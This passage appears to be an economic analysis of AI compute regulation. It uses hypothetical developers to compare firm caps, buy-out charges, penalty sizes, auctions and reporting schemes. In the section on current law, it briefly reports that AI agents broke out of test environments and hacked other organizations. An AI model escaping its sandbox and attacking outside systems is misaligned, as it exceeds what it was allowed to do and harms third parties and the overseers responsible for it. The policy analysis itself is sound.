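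Suppose Birch now also wants ten extra units. If both developers expand, each gains $20 million from a better product. If only one expands, it gains another $30 million by taking customers from the other, which loses $80 million because it loses staff and investors as well as customers. Cedar's results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Birch stops | Birch expands |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar stops | 0 | −80 |
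| Cedar expands, no charge | 50 | 20 |
| Cedar expands, charge of $3 million a unit | 20 | −10 |
| Cedar expands, charge of $7 million a unit | −20 | −50 |

Expanding is worth $50 million to Cedar if Birch stops, but $100 million if Birch expands, because Cedar then also avoids the loss from falling behind. At a charge of $3 million a unit, both developers expand whatever the other does. Each ends up $10 million worse off than if neither had expanded, so their willingness to pay does not show that the extra compute is worth $3 million a unit, even to the industry.

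A charge of $7 million a unit stops both developers only if each expects the other to stop. If Cedar expects Birch to stop, it stops as well. If Cedar expects Birch to pay, it pays too, because it would lose $50 million by paying and $80 million by stopping. The regulator would have to charge more than $10 million a unit to be sure of stopping both.

A firm, enforceable limit assures each developer that its rivals will stay within it, whereas under a buy-out charge Cedar knows that its rival Birch may lawfully expand at any time. The regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to announce in advance that they intend to pay, and letting them withdraw if their rivals don't. But Birch might announce a training run simply to push Cedar into an expensive one.

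Foreign competitors make this harder. If Birch were in a country with no charge, it would probably expand, and even a charge of $9 million a unit would not stop Cedar from expanding too. Carbon markets have a milder version of this problem, which governments often handle by giving free permits to industries that might move abroad. Free permits would keep Cedar from moving, but would not reduce its fear of falling behind Birch.

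Companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of the race with their competitors. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, which Faisal attributes to concern about AI systems improving themselves. The company did this without a charge or limit forcing it to, but six weeks is short compared with a gap of four or five months between competitors.

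## How large must a penalty be to deter a very valuable training run?

Suppose Cedar now expects its 50-unit run to earn $20 billion after costs, because the finished model would put it ahead of Alder and Birch. Cedar still has only 40 permits, and a smaller run would be worth nothing. If the law forbids using more compute than a firm's permits cover, Cedar can either give up the run or go ahead in secret and risk a penalty.

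The usual way to analyze this choice comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by obeying. Let V be the value of the run, F the penalty and p the probability that Cedar has to pay it. If Cedar cares only about its average profit, the penalty deters the run when

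pF > V

If inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding the excess, and always collect the penalty when they do, the penalty must be more than $80 billion.

That assumes Cedar keeps its gains even if inspectors catch it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking the work of contractors who fine-tune models, gives the condition for a cheat who gains only if undetected. The penalty must then exceed V(1 − p)/p, which is $60 billion for Cedar. The difference between the two cases matters more when detection is likely.

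| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if Cedar keeps its gains | Penalty needed if Cedar loses them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 billion | $380 billion |
| 25% | $80 billion | $60 billion |
| 50% | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 90% | $22 billion | $2 billion |

A government can reach the same expected penalty with many inspections and a moderate fine, or with few inspections and a huge one. Inspectors and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. So if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, Becker's reasoning favors a tiny chance of an enormous fine. But he recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. In compute regulation, few developers could pay a $400 billion fine.

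Becker also cites evidence that people who commit serious crimes respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. In his theory, this means they like taking risks. Nobody has shown that this is true of AI executives, but if it is, doubling the number of inspections would deter them more than doubling the fine.

Giving inspectors more time also reduces the necessary penalty. If they have a 25 percent chance of finding a hidden run in each of three years, the overall chance is about 58 percent, and the necessary penalty falls from $80 billion to about $35 billion. A regulator could therefore require developers to keep their training records for years and protect employees who report violations.

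### Penalties based on harm or on gain

If conviction were certain, Becker's ideal fine would equal the harm to others plus the cost of catching the offender. He did not want to deter people who gained more than that, and they would commit the offense and pay the fine. A regulator that wants to stop a run whatever it is worth has to base the penalty on the developer's gain instead.

Basing a penalty on gain is risky because slightly underestimating the gain can leave the penalty too low to deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give the example of someone who would gain $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and charges that amount, the person still comes out $50 ahead, whether the act does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, the person profits only if the court estimates the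 harm at less than $1,000, which is under half the true figure even in the $2,000 case.

They also calculate the effect for a million imaginary people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. When courts misjudge both by up to $1, basing liability on gain makes society 32 percent worse off than it would be with perfect information. When liability is based on harm, the loss is less than 1 percent. Even if courts misjudge harm by up to $25 and gain by only $1, the loss is 35 percent when liability is based on gain and 4 percent when it is based on harm.

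Suppose Cedar's run would do $100 billion of harm to other people. If a regulator estimates Cedar's gain at $19 billion and multiplies by four to allow for the 25 percent chance of detection, it sets a penalty of $76 billion. Cedar goes ahead, because the penalty costs it $19 billion on average, which is less than its gain. A regulator that estimates the harm at $60 billion makes a much larger error, but it sets a penalty of $240 billion, which is enough to deter Cedar.

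However, the regulator must at least know that the harm is much greater than the gain. If it estimated the harm at $10 billion, the penalty would be $40 billion and Cedar would go ahead. Estimates of the harm from AI could easily differ that much, since economists disagree about whether compute does any net harm.

### Whether to run and whether to hide

Now suppose the regulator introduces a buy-out charge of $50 million per missing permit, or $0.5 billion for Cedar's ten. Cedar then has to decide whether to do the run and whether to hide the excess. Let m be the lowest cost of lawfully covering the excess, either by buying permits or by paying the charge.

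- If Cedar stops, it gains nothing.
- If it covers the excess lawfully, it gains V − m.
- If it hides the excess, it gains V − pF on average.

The value of the run affects whether Cedar stops, but it cancels out when Cedar compares paying with hiding. Cedar prefers to pay openly if the expected penalty, pF, is greater than the charge, m. With a charge of $0.5 billion and a 25 percent chance of detection, any penalty above $2 billion is enough. The penalty is the total Cedar pays if caught, so it could consist of the unpaid charge and a fine of a little over $1.5 billion.

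Without the charge, Cedar would have to buy permits from Alder and Birch. If they valued permits as highly as Cedar does, ten could cost $20 billion, and the penalty for hiding the run would have to exceed $80 billion. The penalty would have to be just as large if nobody would sell, because obeying the law would then mean giving up a run worth $20 billion.

| Value of the run | Penalty needed with no charge and no permits for sale | Penalty needed with a charge of $0.5 billion | What the developer does under the charge |
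|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | Stops |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | Pays and runs |
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $2 billion | Pays and runs |
| $200 billion | $800 billion | $2 billion | Pays and runs |

The charge also lets the regulator set the penalty for hiding a run without estimating the run's gain or harm. The regulator needs to know only the chance of detection and the charge, which it chose itself.

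Economists have found the same separation in pollution markets. Stranlund (2011), in *The Economics of Enforcing Market-Based Pollution Control*, shows that a firm holds enough permits to cover its emissions only if the permit price is no higher than the expected penalty for a small violation. The firm decides separately how much to pollute. It pollutes until another ton is worth no more to it than a permit costs, and enforcement changes that amount only by changing the permit price.

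Murphy and Stranlund (2007) tested in the laboratory whether people who gain more from production cheat more. People in groups of eight chose how much of an imaginary product to make, and needed a permit for each unit. Half of them earned more from production than the others. The researchers audited each person with a known probability and fined those they caught making more than their permits allowed. People with more to gain did not cheat more when permits could be traded, but they cheated significantly more when each person had a fixed limit and could not trade.

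Contrary to the theory, people who needed to buy permits, as Cedar does, cheated more than people with permits to sell. But extra enforcement reduced cheating no more among buyers than among sellers, so the experiment gives a regulator no reason to concentrate its inspections on buyers.

The theory assumes that a developer can buy any number of permits at the going price. In a market with three developers, only a buy-out charge would guarantee this.

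### What the charge gives up

The drawback is that every developer whose run is worth more than the charge can lawfully exceed the cap. Cedar pays $0.5 billion, 2.5 percent of what it expects to earn, and trains the model. The regulator at least knows about the run and can inspect it, which would be harder if Cedar had hidden it.

A higher charge deters more runs but is harder to enforce. The highest enforceable charge is pF, the chance of detection times the penalty, so with a 25 percent chance of detection the penalty must be at least four times the charge. To stop a run worth $20 billion, the charge would have to exceed $20 billion, and the penalty for hiding would again have to exceed $80 billion. A charge therefore makes honest reporting much easier to enforce, but stopping a valuable run still requires just as large a penalty.

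A regulator could partly compensate by issuing fewer permits. In his 2009 paper on safety valves, Stranlund finds that the best combination of permits and a buy-out charge always has fewer permits than the best cap with no buy-out. If costs are as likely to turn out high as low, total pollution under the combination will more often be below that cap than above it. But he assumes that uncertainty about harm is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, which is doubtful for AI.

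If the government could also take the model away from a developer that hid its excess, it might not need a fine to enforce the charge. If Cedar hid its excess, it would then face a 25 percent chance of losing $20 billion, an average loss of $5 billion, which is ten times the charge.

### Why not let the penalty serve as the charge?

Stranlund recommends an openly stated price ceiling, with enough enforcement that everyone complies. A fixed penalty also limits the permit price, so a legislature could instead omit the separate charge, set the expected penalty at $0.5 billion, and let developers break the rules when compute was valuable enough. Stranlund argues against this because investigations and lawsuits cost money, the public may resent widespread lawbreaking, and the regulator does more monitoring than it needs to when permits are cheap.

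Stranlund (2007), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, similarly concludes that when the penalty per ton is constant, a regulator can meet a pollution target most cheaply by making every firm comply, because it then has no penalties to collect. The chance of detection needed to make firms comply is the permit price divided by the penalty per permit. With a total penalty of $5 billion, a 10 percent chance would be enough to make Cedar pay a charge of $0.5 billion. If its only lawful option were to buy permits for $20 billion, the chance would have to be 400 percent, which is impossible.

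Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that the chance of detection needed for deterrence changes with the permit price. If the penalty is $2 billion, that chance is 25 percent when ten permits cost $0.5 billion, but only 5 percent when they cost $0.1 billion. Stranlund and Moffitt (2014), in *Enforcement and price controls in emissions trading*, show how uncertainty about firms' costs can spread to the cost of enforcement in this way. A penalty of four times the permit price would keep the necessary chance at 25 percent. To guard against sham trades, a compute regulator would do better to use four times the buy-out charge, or $200 million for each hidden unit, though that would sometimes be more than necessary.

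The law should also punish a false report more harshly than an admitted shortage. A developer that reports ten missing permits is certain to be charged for them, so the charge need not be raised to offset a low chance of detection. Stranlund argues that in carbon markets where firms can save permits and must make up any shortage, a high penalty for lacking permits does little good, while a high penalty for false reports reduces the need for inspections.

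He and two colleagues tested this in another laboratory market. The penalty for lacking permits was about a quarter of the expected permit price, yet about 92 percent of decisions complied with the permit rules and 96 percent with the reporting rules. When they halved the chance of an audit, nearly all the resulting violations were false reports. If a compute law imposed the same $2 billion penalty for an admitted shortage as for a hidden one, Cedar would have no reason to admit a shortage.

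### Penalties in current law

Current penalties mostly punish missing safeguards, missing reports or unlicensed exports, not excess compute, but their size shows how large a penalty legislatures have been willing to threaten. The table applies them to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and assumes a 25 percent chance of detection.

| Law or bill | What it punishes | Penalty for the company | Largest charge it could enforce |
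|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Failing to assess risks, report incidents or give information about a general-purpose model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; here, $1.5 billion | $375 million |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Missing or false safety reports, or breaking the company's own safety rules | Up to $1 million per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar failures | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | $750,000 per later violation |
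| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Releasing an advanced model without taking part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day | About $91 million if the violation lasts a year |
| US Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Exporting without a required license | Up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is higher | Half the value of the transaction |

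The European maximum fine is the largest for a company of this size, but it would still be too small to make Cedar pay a $0.5 billion charge. A fine of 3 percent of revenue reaches $2 billion only when revenue is about $67 billion, and $80 billion only when revenue is almost $2.7 trillion.

Turnover is also a poor guide to the value of a run. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined up to about $12 billion because its turnover was around $400 billion in 2025, but most of that turnover came from advertising and other older businesses. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could be fined at most €15 million, even if its run were worth as much as Google's.

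The state penalties are tiny compared with training costs. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. At MIRI's rough figure of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, such a run costs at least $100 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation is no more than 1 percent of the cost. OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute about every ten minutes in 2026. The threshold could also exclude most of Anthropic's recent models, and a larger fine would not change that.

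The European Commission's enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for incorrect or misleading answers to these requests as for the violations they might conceal, so a developer already facing the full fine may see little extra risk in lying.

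In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI because their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The Commission had not fined either company, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. If the Commission punished disclosed incidents as heavily as concealed ones, other developers would have a reason not to disclose theirs.

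Another European law allows larger fines. ChatGPT must meet stricter rules under the Digital Services Act from the end of December, and breaches can bring fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion, enough to enforce Cedar's charge. But these rules cover matters such as illegal content and child safety, not training. Actual fines can also be much smaller than the maximum. In July 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the same act. With a 25 percent chance of detection, a fine of that size could enforce a charge of only about €138 million.

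American export law comes closest to punishing compute itself, because the penalty grows with the value of the chips. To supply its ten excess units within four months, Cedar would need roughly 24,000 H200 chips, worth about $650 million. A penalty of twice that value would be $1.3 billion, and a 25 percent chance of detection reduces the expected penalty to $325 million. This might worry a smuggler who earns a modest markup on the chips, but it is small compared with a run worth $20 billion.

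The government often settles for less than the maximum penalty. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required licenses. The maximum would have been about $2.2 billion.

### Daily fines and repeat offenses

A daily fine suits a failure that continues, such as a missing report, better than a training run that is already over. At $1 million a day, the fine would take about five and a half years to reach $2 billion. If the regulator counted only the days of training, Cedar would pay about $120 million for a four-month run.

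Daily fines could work better if they continued for as long as the developer used the model. Suppose Cedar's model earns its $20 billion evenly over two years, or about $27 million a day. Once inspectors have found the run, a daily fine above that amount makit cheaper to switch the model off, however small the original chance of detection was. But the fine cannot undo harm the model has already done or recover stolen copies.

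When a law caps the fine per violation at a fixed amount, the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. SB 53 doesn't define this precisely, so a prosecutor might try to count every missed requirement, every model or even every day as a separate violation. To reach $2 billion, the prosecutor would need to prove 2,000 violations, each fined at the maximum of $1 million.

Higher fines for repeat offenders, such as Christoph's escalating penalties, have little effect on a developer that expects one run to decide its future. A regulator could instead bar offenders from buying permits or paying the charge in later years. Suppose Cedar expects three more runs, each worth $19.5 billion after the charge. Losing all three would cost it $58.5 billion. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is about $14.6 billion, far more than the $0.5 billion Cedar would save by hiding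 its excess. The ban would still not stop Cedar from hiding a $20 billion run that it had no lawful way to do. The threat is also weaker if Cedar thinks that winning now would make later runs unnecessary.

### Personal liability

A penalty on an executive has to outweigh only what the executive gains, which is usually a small part of the run's value. An executive who owns 1 percent of Cedar would gain about $200 million. But with a 25 percent chance of detection, a fine would still have to exceed $800 million, which might be more than the person owns. Cedar could also promise to cover the fine.

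Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that if fines cost society nothing and offenders are risk-neutral, the best fine takes everything an offender has. Once a fine does that, only a different punishment can deter more. Prison is the obvious one, because a company can't serve a sentence for its executives. But prison is expensive for society, and prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof, which lowers the chance of conviction.

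Governments already use personal liability to enforce emissions reports. Stranlund explains that each site in the American sulfur dioxide market must name one person who is responsible for the accuracy of its reports and can face civil and criminal penalties. Some European countries can imprison people for false carbon reports. American export law allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. For AI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that countries could plausibly use prison sentences to enforce an international ban on certain research.

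A compute law could likewise require a named executive to sign each report of training compute. Signing a false figure would be a clear personal offense that is easier to prove than responsibility for a dangerous model. The executive would also have a reason to check the figures, and employees who knew a figure was false could identify who had lied.

### Do governments impose large penalties?

A common objection is that governments rarely impose very large penalties, so developers would not take them seriously. The European carbon market offers some evidence for this. Calel, Dechêzlepretre and Venmans (2023) estimate in *Policing carbon markets* that national regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines for excess emissions, but public records show only €2.1 billion. Regulators told the researchers that they were wary of too many legal battles over fines and often preferred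 to help companies comply.

Yet most companies in the market obeyed the rules, even in countries that reported no enforcement against violators. Differences in the probability and size of fines explained only 12 percent of the differences in compliance. Economists call high compliance despite weak enforcement "Harrington's paradox". Calel and colleagues looked at whether other measures, such as publishing offenders' names, could explain it, but generally found no evidence that these measures worked.

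Penalties can also be rare because they deter violations. Stranlund notes that penalties in the American sulfur dioxide market and the European carbon market are so far above permit prices that regulators seldom need to apply them. The uncollected European fines show that penalties are also rare partly because regulators are lenient.

Neither reply is very reassuring about a $20 billion training run. Carbon permits were usually much cheaper than the fine, so most companies had little to gain by cheating. Calel and colleagues doubt that the regulators' approach will be enough once caps tighten and compliance costs more. They also found signs that some companies lied about their emissions when the European fine went up in 2008. In many kinds of genuine data, about 30 percent of figures begin with the digit 1 and fewer begin with each higher digit, a pattern called Benford's law. When the fine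 rose, the emissions figures from smaller sites, which faced looser monitoring, departed from this pattern.

The objection is weaker when the penalty only has to enforce a charge. Suppose a compute regulator detected 25 percent of hidden runs and, like the European regulators, collected about 16 percent of the fines due. Fines would then have to be about six times as large to have the same effect. The penalty needed to make Cedar pay the $0.5 billion charge would rise from $2 billion to about $12 billion, while the penalty needed to stop its $20 billion run would rise from $80 billion to almost $500 billion. Spending more on collection would be worthwhile under either rule, but a developer with $50 billion in revenue could afford only the $12 billion penalty.

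## How can the charge be set when nobody knows what the run is worth?

Cedar's $20 billion run was easy to analyze because everyone knew its value. A real regulator would have to set the charge in advance, and some of the runs it covered might be worth hundreds of times as much as others.

Suppose the values of runs follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the median is $1 billion and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5, about two-thirds of runs are worth between $0.2 billion and $4.5 billion, but a few enormous values pull the mean up to about $3.1 billion.

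Suppose also that no run can go ahead without excess compute, so each developer compares the total charge with the value of the whole run. If run values have median m and log standard deviation s, their mean is m·e^(s²/2), and only 1 percent of developers would pay a charge of m·e^(2.33s).

| Log standard deviation | Mean value | Runs worth more than the mean | Charge that 10% would pay | Charge that 1% would pay |
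|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 billion | 31% | $3.6 billion | $10 billion |
| 1.5 | $3.1 billion | 23% | $6.8 billion | $33 billion |
| 2 | $7.4 billion | 16% | $13 billion | $105 billion |

If the log standard deviation of run values is 1.5, a charge equal to the mean value is still worth paying for 23 percent of runs. Those runs account for about 77 percent of the total value, so the charge mostly stops the runs that matter least to developers. Reducing the proportion of runs worth paying for to 1 percent would take a charge of about $33 billion, or about $105 billion if the log standard deviation is 2 and the median is the same. A regulator could therefore know the median exactly and still set the charge at about a third of what is needed.

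### Which uncertainty matters?

If the charge is meant to make developers pay for the harm they do, the regulator needs to estimate the harm but not the value of the run. Suppose the excess compute for a run does $5 billion of expected harm. A charge of $5 billion lets about 14 percent of runs go ahead if the log standard deviation of run values is 1.5, and about 21 percent if it is 2. Either result is fine, because every run that goes ahead is worth more than the expected harm.

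If the aim is to keep nearly everyone within the cap, the charge has to exceed almost any value a run might have. The legislature can then use the estimate of harm to decide whether to have a firm cap, but not to decide how high the charge must be to protect it.

A government that wants to raise money also needs to know what runs are worth. With a log standard deviation of 1.5, a charge of about $4.3 billion would raise the most. About one developer in six would pay it, raising an average of $0.7 billion per planned run. The $33 billion charge would raise less than half as much.

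Cropper (1985), in *Economic Incentives for Pollution Control*, notes that ignorance about firms' costs and ignorance about harm call for different remedies. Firms usually know their own costs better than the government does, so the government can try to get that information from them. Ignorance about harm is more often a gap in the science, and no firm has the answer. AI developers may be a partial exception, since they often learn about a model's dangers before anyone else.

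### Evidence about the value of runs

A developer normally starts a run only if it expects to earn back the cost, so the training cost is a minimum estimate of what the developer expects the run to earn. Company accounts seldom show this cost separately. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), but that figure includes the cost of running its models for customers.

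The ratio of revenue to cost also changes quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that these costs fell from 201 percent of Anthropic's revenue to 55 percent in a year. A regulator that used the old ratio to predict revenue from cost would have underestimated revenue by a factor of almost four.

Revenue is a closer measure of what a run is worth, but it arrives after the run and comes from several models at once. It also leaves out a model's value inside the company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growing use of AI in its own research may speed up its models' capabilities faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A model used only to build its successor would earn nothing from customers but might still be the developer's most valuable.

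A company's market value should reflect these hidden benefits, because investors pay for future profits from every source, but it changes far too much to reveal the value of one run. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. On the company's first day of trading in November, its shares opened at $111.50 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That fall cut its market value by roughly $260 billion, about eight times the $33 billion charge.

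The market value also includes what investors expect from many models that don't exist yet. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Market values are more useful for judging what a developer could afford. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a company whose investors believed in the run could probably afford a $33 billion charge.

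The regulator could also use what developers pay for computing power as a rough guide to what a run is worth. By November, Anthropic had computing commitments of nearly $900 billion. But developers have to book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, so the contracts reflect old expectations. The market price also shows only what compute is worth to the buyer who is just willing to pay it, and the most valuable run might be worth many times what its compute costs.

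### Linking the charge to an auction

If developers have to bid for permits, they must back their estimates of a run's worth with money. Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits, every winner pays the highest rejected bid, and the buy-out charge is three times that price. Alder and Birch each want 30 permits and bid $8 million per permit. Cedar wants 50 and bids $5 million per permit. Alder and Birch get 30 each, and Cedar gets the remaining 40. Cedar's bids for another 10 are rejected, so the price is $5 million per permit and the charge is $15 million per missing permit.

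Such a charge rises and falls with demand, and two developers cannot move it with a sham trade, as they could if the regulator used ordinary market prices. But the auction price depends on the highest losing bid, so it can be far below what the compute is worth to the winners. If Birch's run were worth $2 billion a unit, Birch would still only have to beat Cedar's bid, and the price would stay at $5 million. If Birch later needed more compute, it would readily pay the $15 million charge. In the lognormal example, if the auction price reflected the median run, the regulator would have to set the charge at 33 times that price for only 1 percent of developers to be willing to pay it.

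Developers can also bid less than a permit is worth to them. Montero (2006), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, explains that when everyone pays the same price, a low bid for the last few permits makes all the others cheaper. Prices can fall far below their competitive level even with many bidders.

Linking the charge to the price makes this worse. If Cedar bids only $1 million, it still gets the 40 permits that Alder and Birch don't want, and it saves $160 million on them. The charge also falls to $3 million, so Cedar pays for ten more units, as it did in the first example.

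A minimum charge would prevent this if the regulator chose it without looking at the bids. Montero warns that firms would have a reason to bid low if their bids helped determine a minimum price.

### A charge that rises with the excess

The regulator could publish a schedule in which each additional unit costs more than the last. It could then infer something about the value of a developer's run from how many units the developer buys.

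Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, a 1978 sequel to his comparison of prices and quantities, asked what payment rule works best when costs and benefits are uncertain. If marginal costs and benefits are straight lines, the best rule combines an ordinary price with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. For excess compute, the charge for one more unit is

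t + w(q − T)

where t is the basic charge, q the number of excess units, T the target and w the weight on the target. A weight of zero gives a flat charge, and an infinite weight gives a firm limit. For a single developer, Weitzman's solution makes the weight

w = (h + rc) / (1 − r)

As before, h is how fast marginal harm rises with each unit, and c is how fast marginal value falls. The new term, r, is how much marginal harm tends to increase when marginal value turns out a dollar higher than expected. If value and harm are unrelated, r is zero and the charge rises as fast as marginal harm does.

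The more interesting case for AI is when more valuable compute is also more dangerous. Take the earlier example, in which the marginal value is a − q billion dollars and a is equally likely to be 6 or 14. Suppose each unit does $6 billion of harm when a is 6 and $10 billion when a is 14. Ideally, developers would use no excess units in the first case and four in the second. Here h is 0, c is 1 and r is 0.5, so w is 1. With a basic charge of $8 billion and a target of two units, the charge for one more unit is 6 + q billion dollars. Developers then use the ideal amount in both cases. Under a flat charge of $8 billion, they would use six units in the second case.

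The charge should rise in this example, even though the tenth unit does no more harm than the first, because a developer that wants many units probably has a valuable project, and valuable projects are more dangerous. If r were greater than 1, the ideal amount of compute would fall as compute became more valuable. Weitzman notes that no payment rule could make firms behave that way.

With several firms, Weitzman's rule sets a different target for each one. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, think regulators rarely use such rules because they are too complicated. They look for the best single schedule for all firms and find that the charge should rise with each unit by

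h(Nu + v) / (u + v + d)

where N is the number of firms, u measures surprises that affect all of them, v measures surprises that affect only one, and d measures differences that the regulator can already see. The schedule should be steep if firms' fortunes rise and fall together, as AI developers' probably do. It should be flatter if some firms are plainly much bigger users than others.

The regulator expects a first excess unit to be worth $10 billion to each of Alder, Birch and Cedar, and each further unit to be worth $1 billion less. Marginal harm rises by $1 billion with each excess unit that any of them uses. If each uses 2.5 units, or 7.5 in total, the last unit is worth $7.5 billion and does $7.5 billion of harm, so the best flat charge is $7.5 billion per unit. If shared and individual surprises are equally large, and there are no visible differences between the developers, the rising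 charge should increase by $2 billion per unit and equal $7.5 billion at 2.5 units. In steps, a developer would pay $3.5 billion for its first unit, then $5.5 billion, $7.5 billion, $9.5 billion and $11.5 billion for the next four.

| Value of the first excess unit | Ideal total use | Use under a flat charge of 7.5 | Use under the rising charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for all three | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
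| 10 for all three | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 16 for all three | 12 | 25.5 | 13.5 |
| 16 for Cedar, 10 for the others | 9 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

The last column uses a smooth version of the schedule. The rising charge does far better when compute is unexpectedly valuable to everyone. In the last row, the total is nearly right, but Cedar stops when another unit is worth 11.5 to it, while Alder and Birch stop at 7.5. Moving a unit from Alder to Cedar would create more value without using more compute. Kennedy and colleagues consider this misallocation the main drawback of a single rising schedule.

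They also ran 30,000 simulations with two firms. The best flat charge cost society 0.71 percent more than the ideal outcome on average and 12 percent more in the worst case. A smoothly rising charge cost 0.30 percent more on average and 2.7 percent more at worst. Roberts and Spence's combination of tradable permits, a charge and a subsidy did slightly better on average, at 0.21 percent, but its worst case was 5 percent. These gaps are small partly because the firms differed little, since without regulation the largest possible polluter would have emitted only three times as much as the smallest. The runs in the lognormal example differ far more, with the most valuable 1 percent worth at least a thousand times as much as the least valuable 1 percent.

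A rising charge has other weaknesses for compute. A developer could split its excess among several subsidiaries so that each paid only the lowest rates. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count companies under common control as one. The schedule is also designed for developers that can choose how many units to buy. If a run smaller than 50 units is worth nothing to Cedar, the rising charge works like a single price, because Cedar will consider only the total bill for its ten excess units, which is $125 billion under this schedule.

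### Asking developers what compute is worth

If the regulator asked developers what a run is worth, their answers would depend on how it planned to use them. Cropper shows that if firms' reports determine a pollution tax, each firm will understate its cost of cutting pollution, because that lowers the tax. If the reports determine how many free permits each firm gets, firms have a reason to overstate that cost.

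In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel found a way to make these two temptations counteract each other. Firms report how much they would pay for each further unit. The regulator adds up the reports and issues permits up to the point where the reported value of another unit equals the harm that unit does. It also promises to buy back unused permits at that value. Firms have to buy all their permits at the market price.

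Suppose developers' true marginal value is 14 − q billion dollars and marginal harm is q billion dollars, where q is their total excess use. The ideal total is seven units, because marginal value and marginal harm are then both $7 billion.

| Reported value of the first unit | Permits issued | Buy-back price | Market price | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (too low) | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 14 (true) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
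| 18 (too high) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

If developers understate the value, the regulator issues too few permits and competition for them drives up the price. If they exaggerate it, the regulator issues too many but pays a high price for unused ones, so nobody will sell a permit for less. The market price is the higher of the true marginal value and the marginal harm, both at the number of permits issued. It is lowest where the two are equal, which happens when everyone tells the truth. Every developer buys permits and wants a low price, so each does best to be honest if it expects the others to be.

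Basing a buy-out charge on the same reports would reward developers for understating value. Suppose developers reported 10 and the regulator let them pay the reported value of 5 for each missing permit. The market price could not rise above 5, so lying would save them money, and they would use nine units. Setting the charge at several times the reported value would not help, because developers could report an even lower figure. The regulator would have to base the charge on something else, such as its estimate of harm, and use the reports only to decide how many permits to issue.

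Kwerel's scheme also fails if the regulator gives the permits away. Montero proves that firms will then exaggerate as much as they can. If the developers in the example reported 30, they would get 15 free permits and could sell them all back for $15 billion each, making $225 billion without using any excess compute. If they told the truth, they would get seven permits and gain $73.5 billion from using them.

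According to *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control*, the scheme also stops rewarding honesty if citizens buy permits to reduce pollution, although a version with a minimum price still rewards it. People worried about AI might well buy compute permits to reduce compute use.

For compute, the most serious problem is the small number of developers. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980), in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, point out that Kwerel's scheme needs perfect competition in the permit market, which usually means many firms. They propose a tax under which each firm does best by reporting its costs truthfully, whatever other firms report. Apart from a fixed sum, each firm pays for the total harm from pollution plus the other firms' costs of cutting it. Together with its own costs of cutting pollution, this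 means the firm bears the full cost to society, so it wants the regulator to minimise that cost.

That tax doesn't prevent collusion. Cropper reports a general result that no tax can guarantee truthful answers from firms that form coalitions. Alder, Birch and Cedar would find it much easier to coordinate their answers than hundreds of power stations would.

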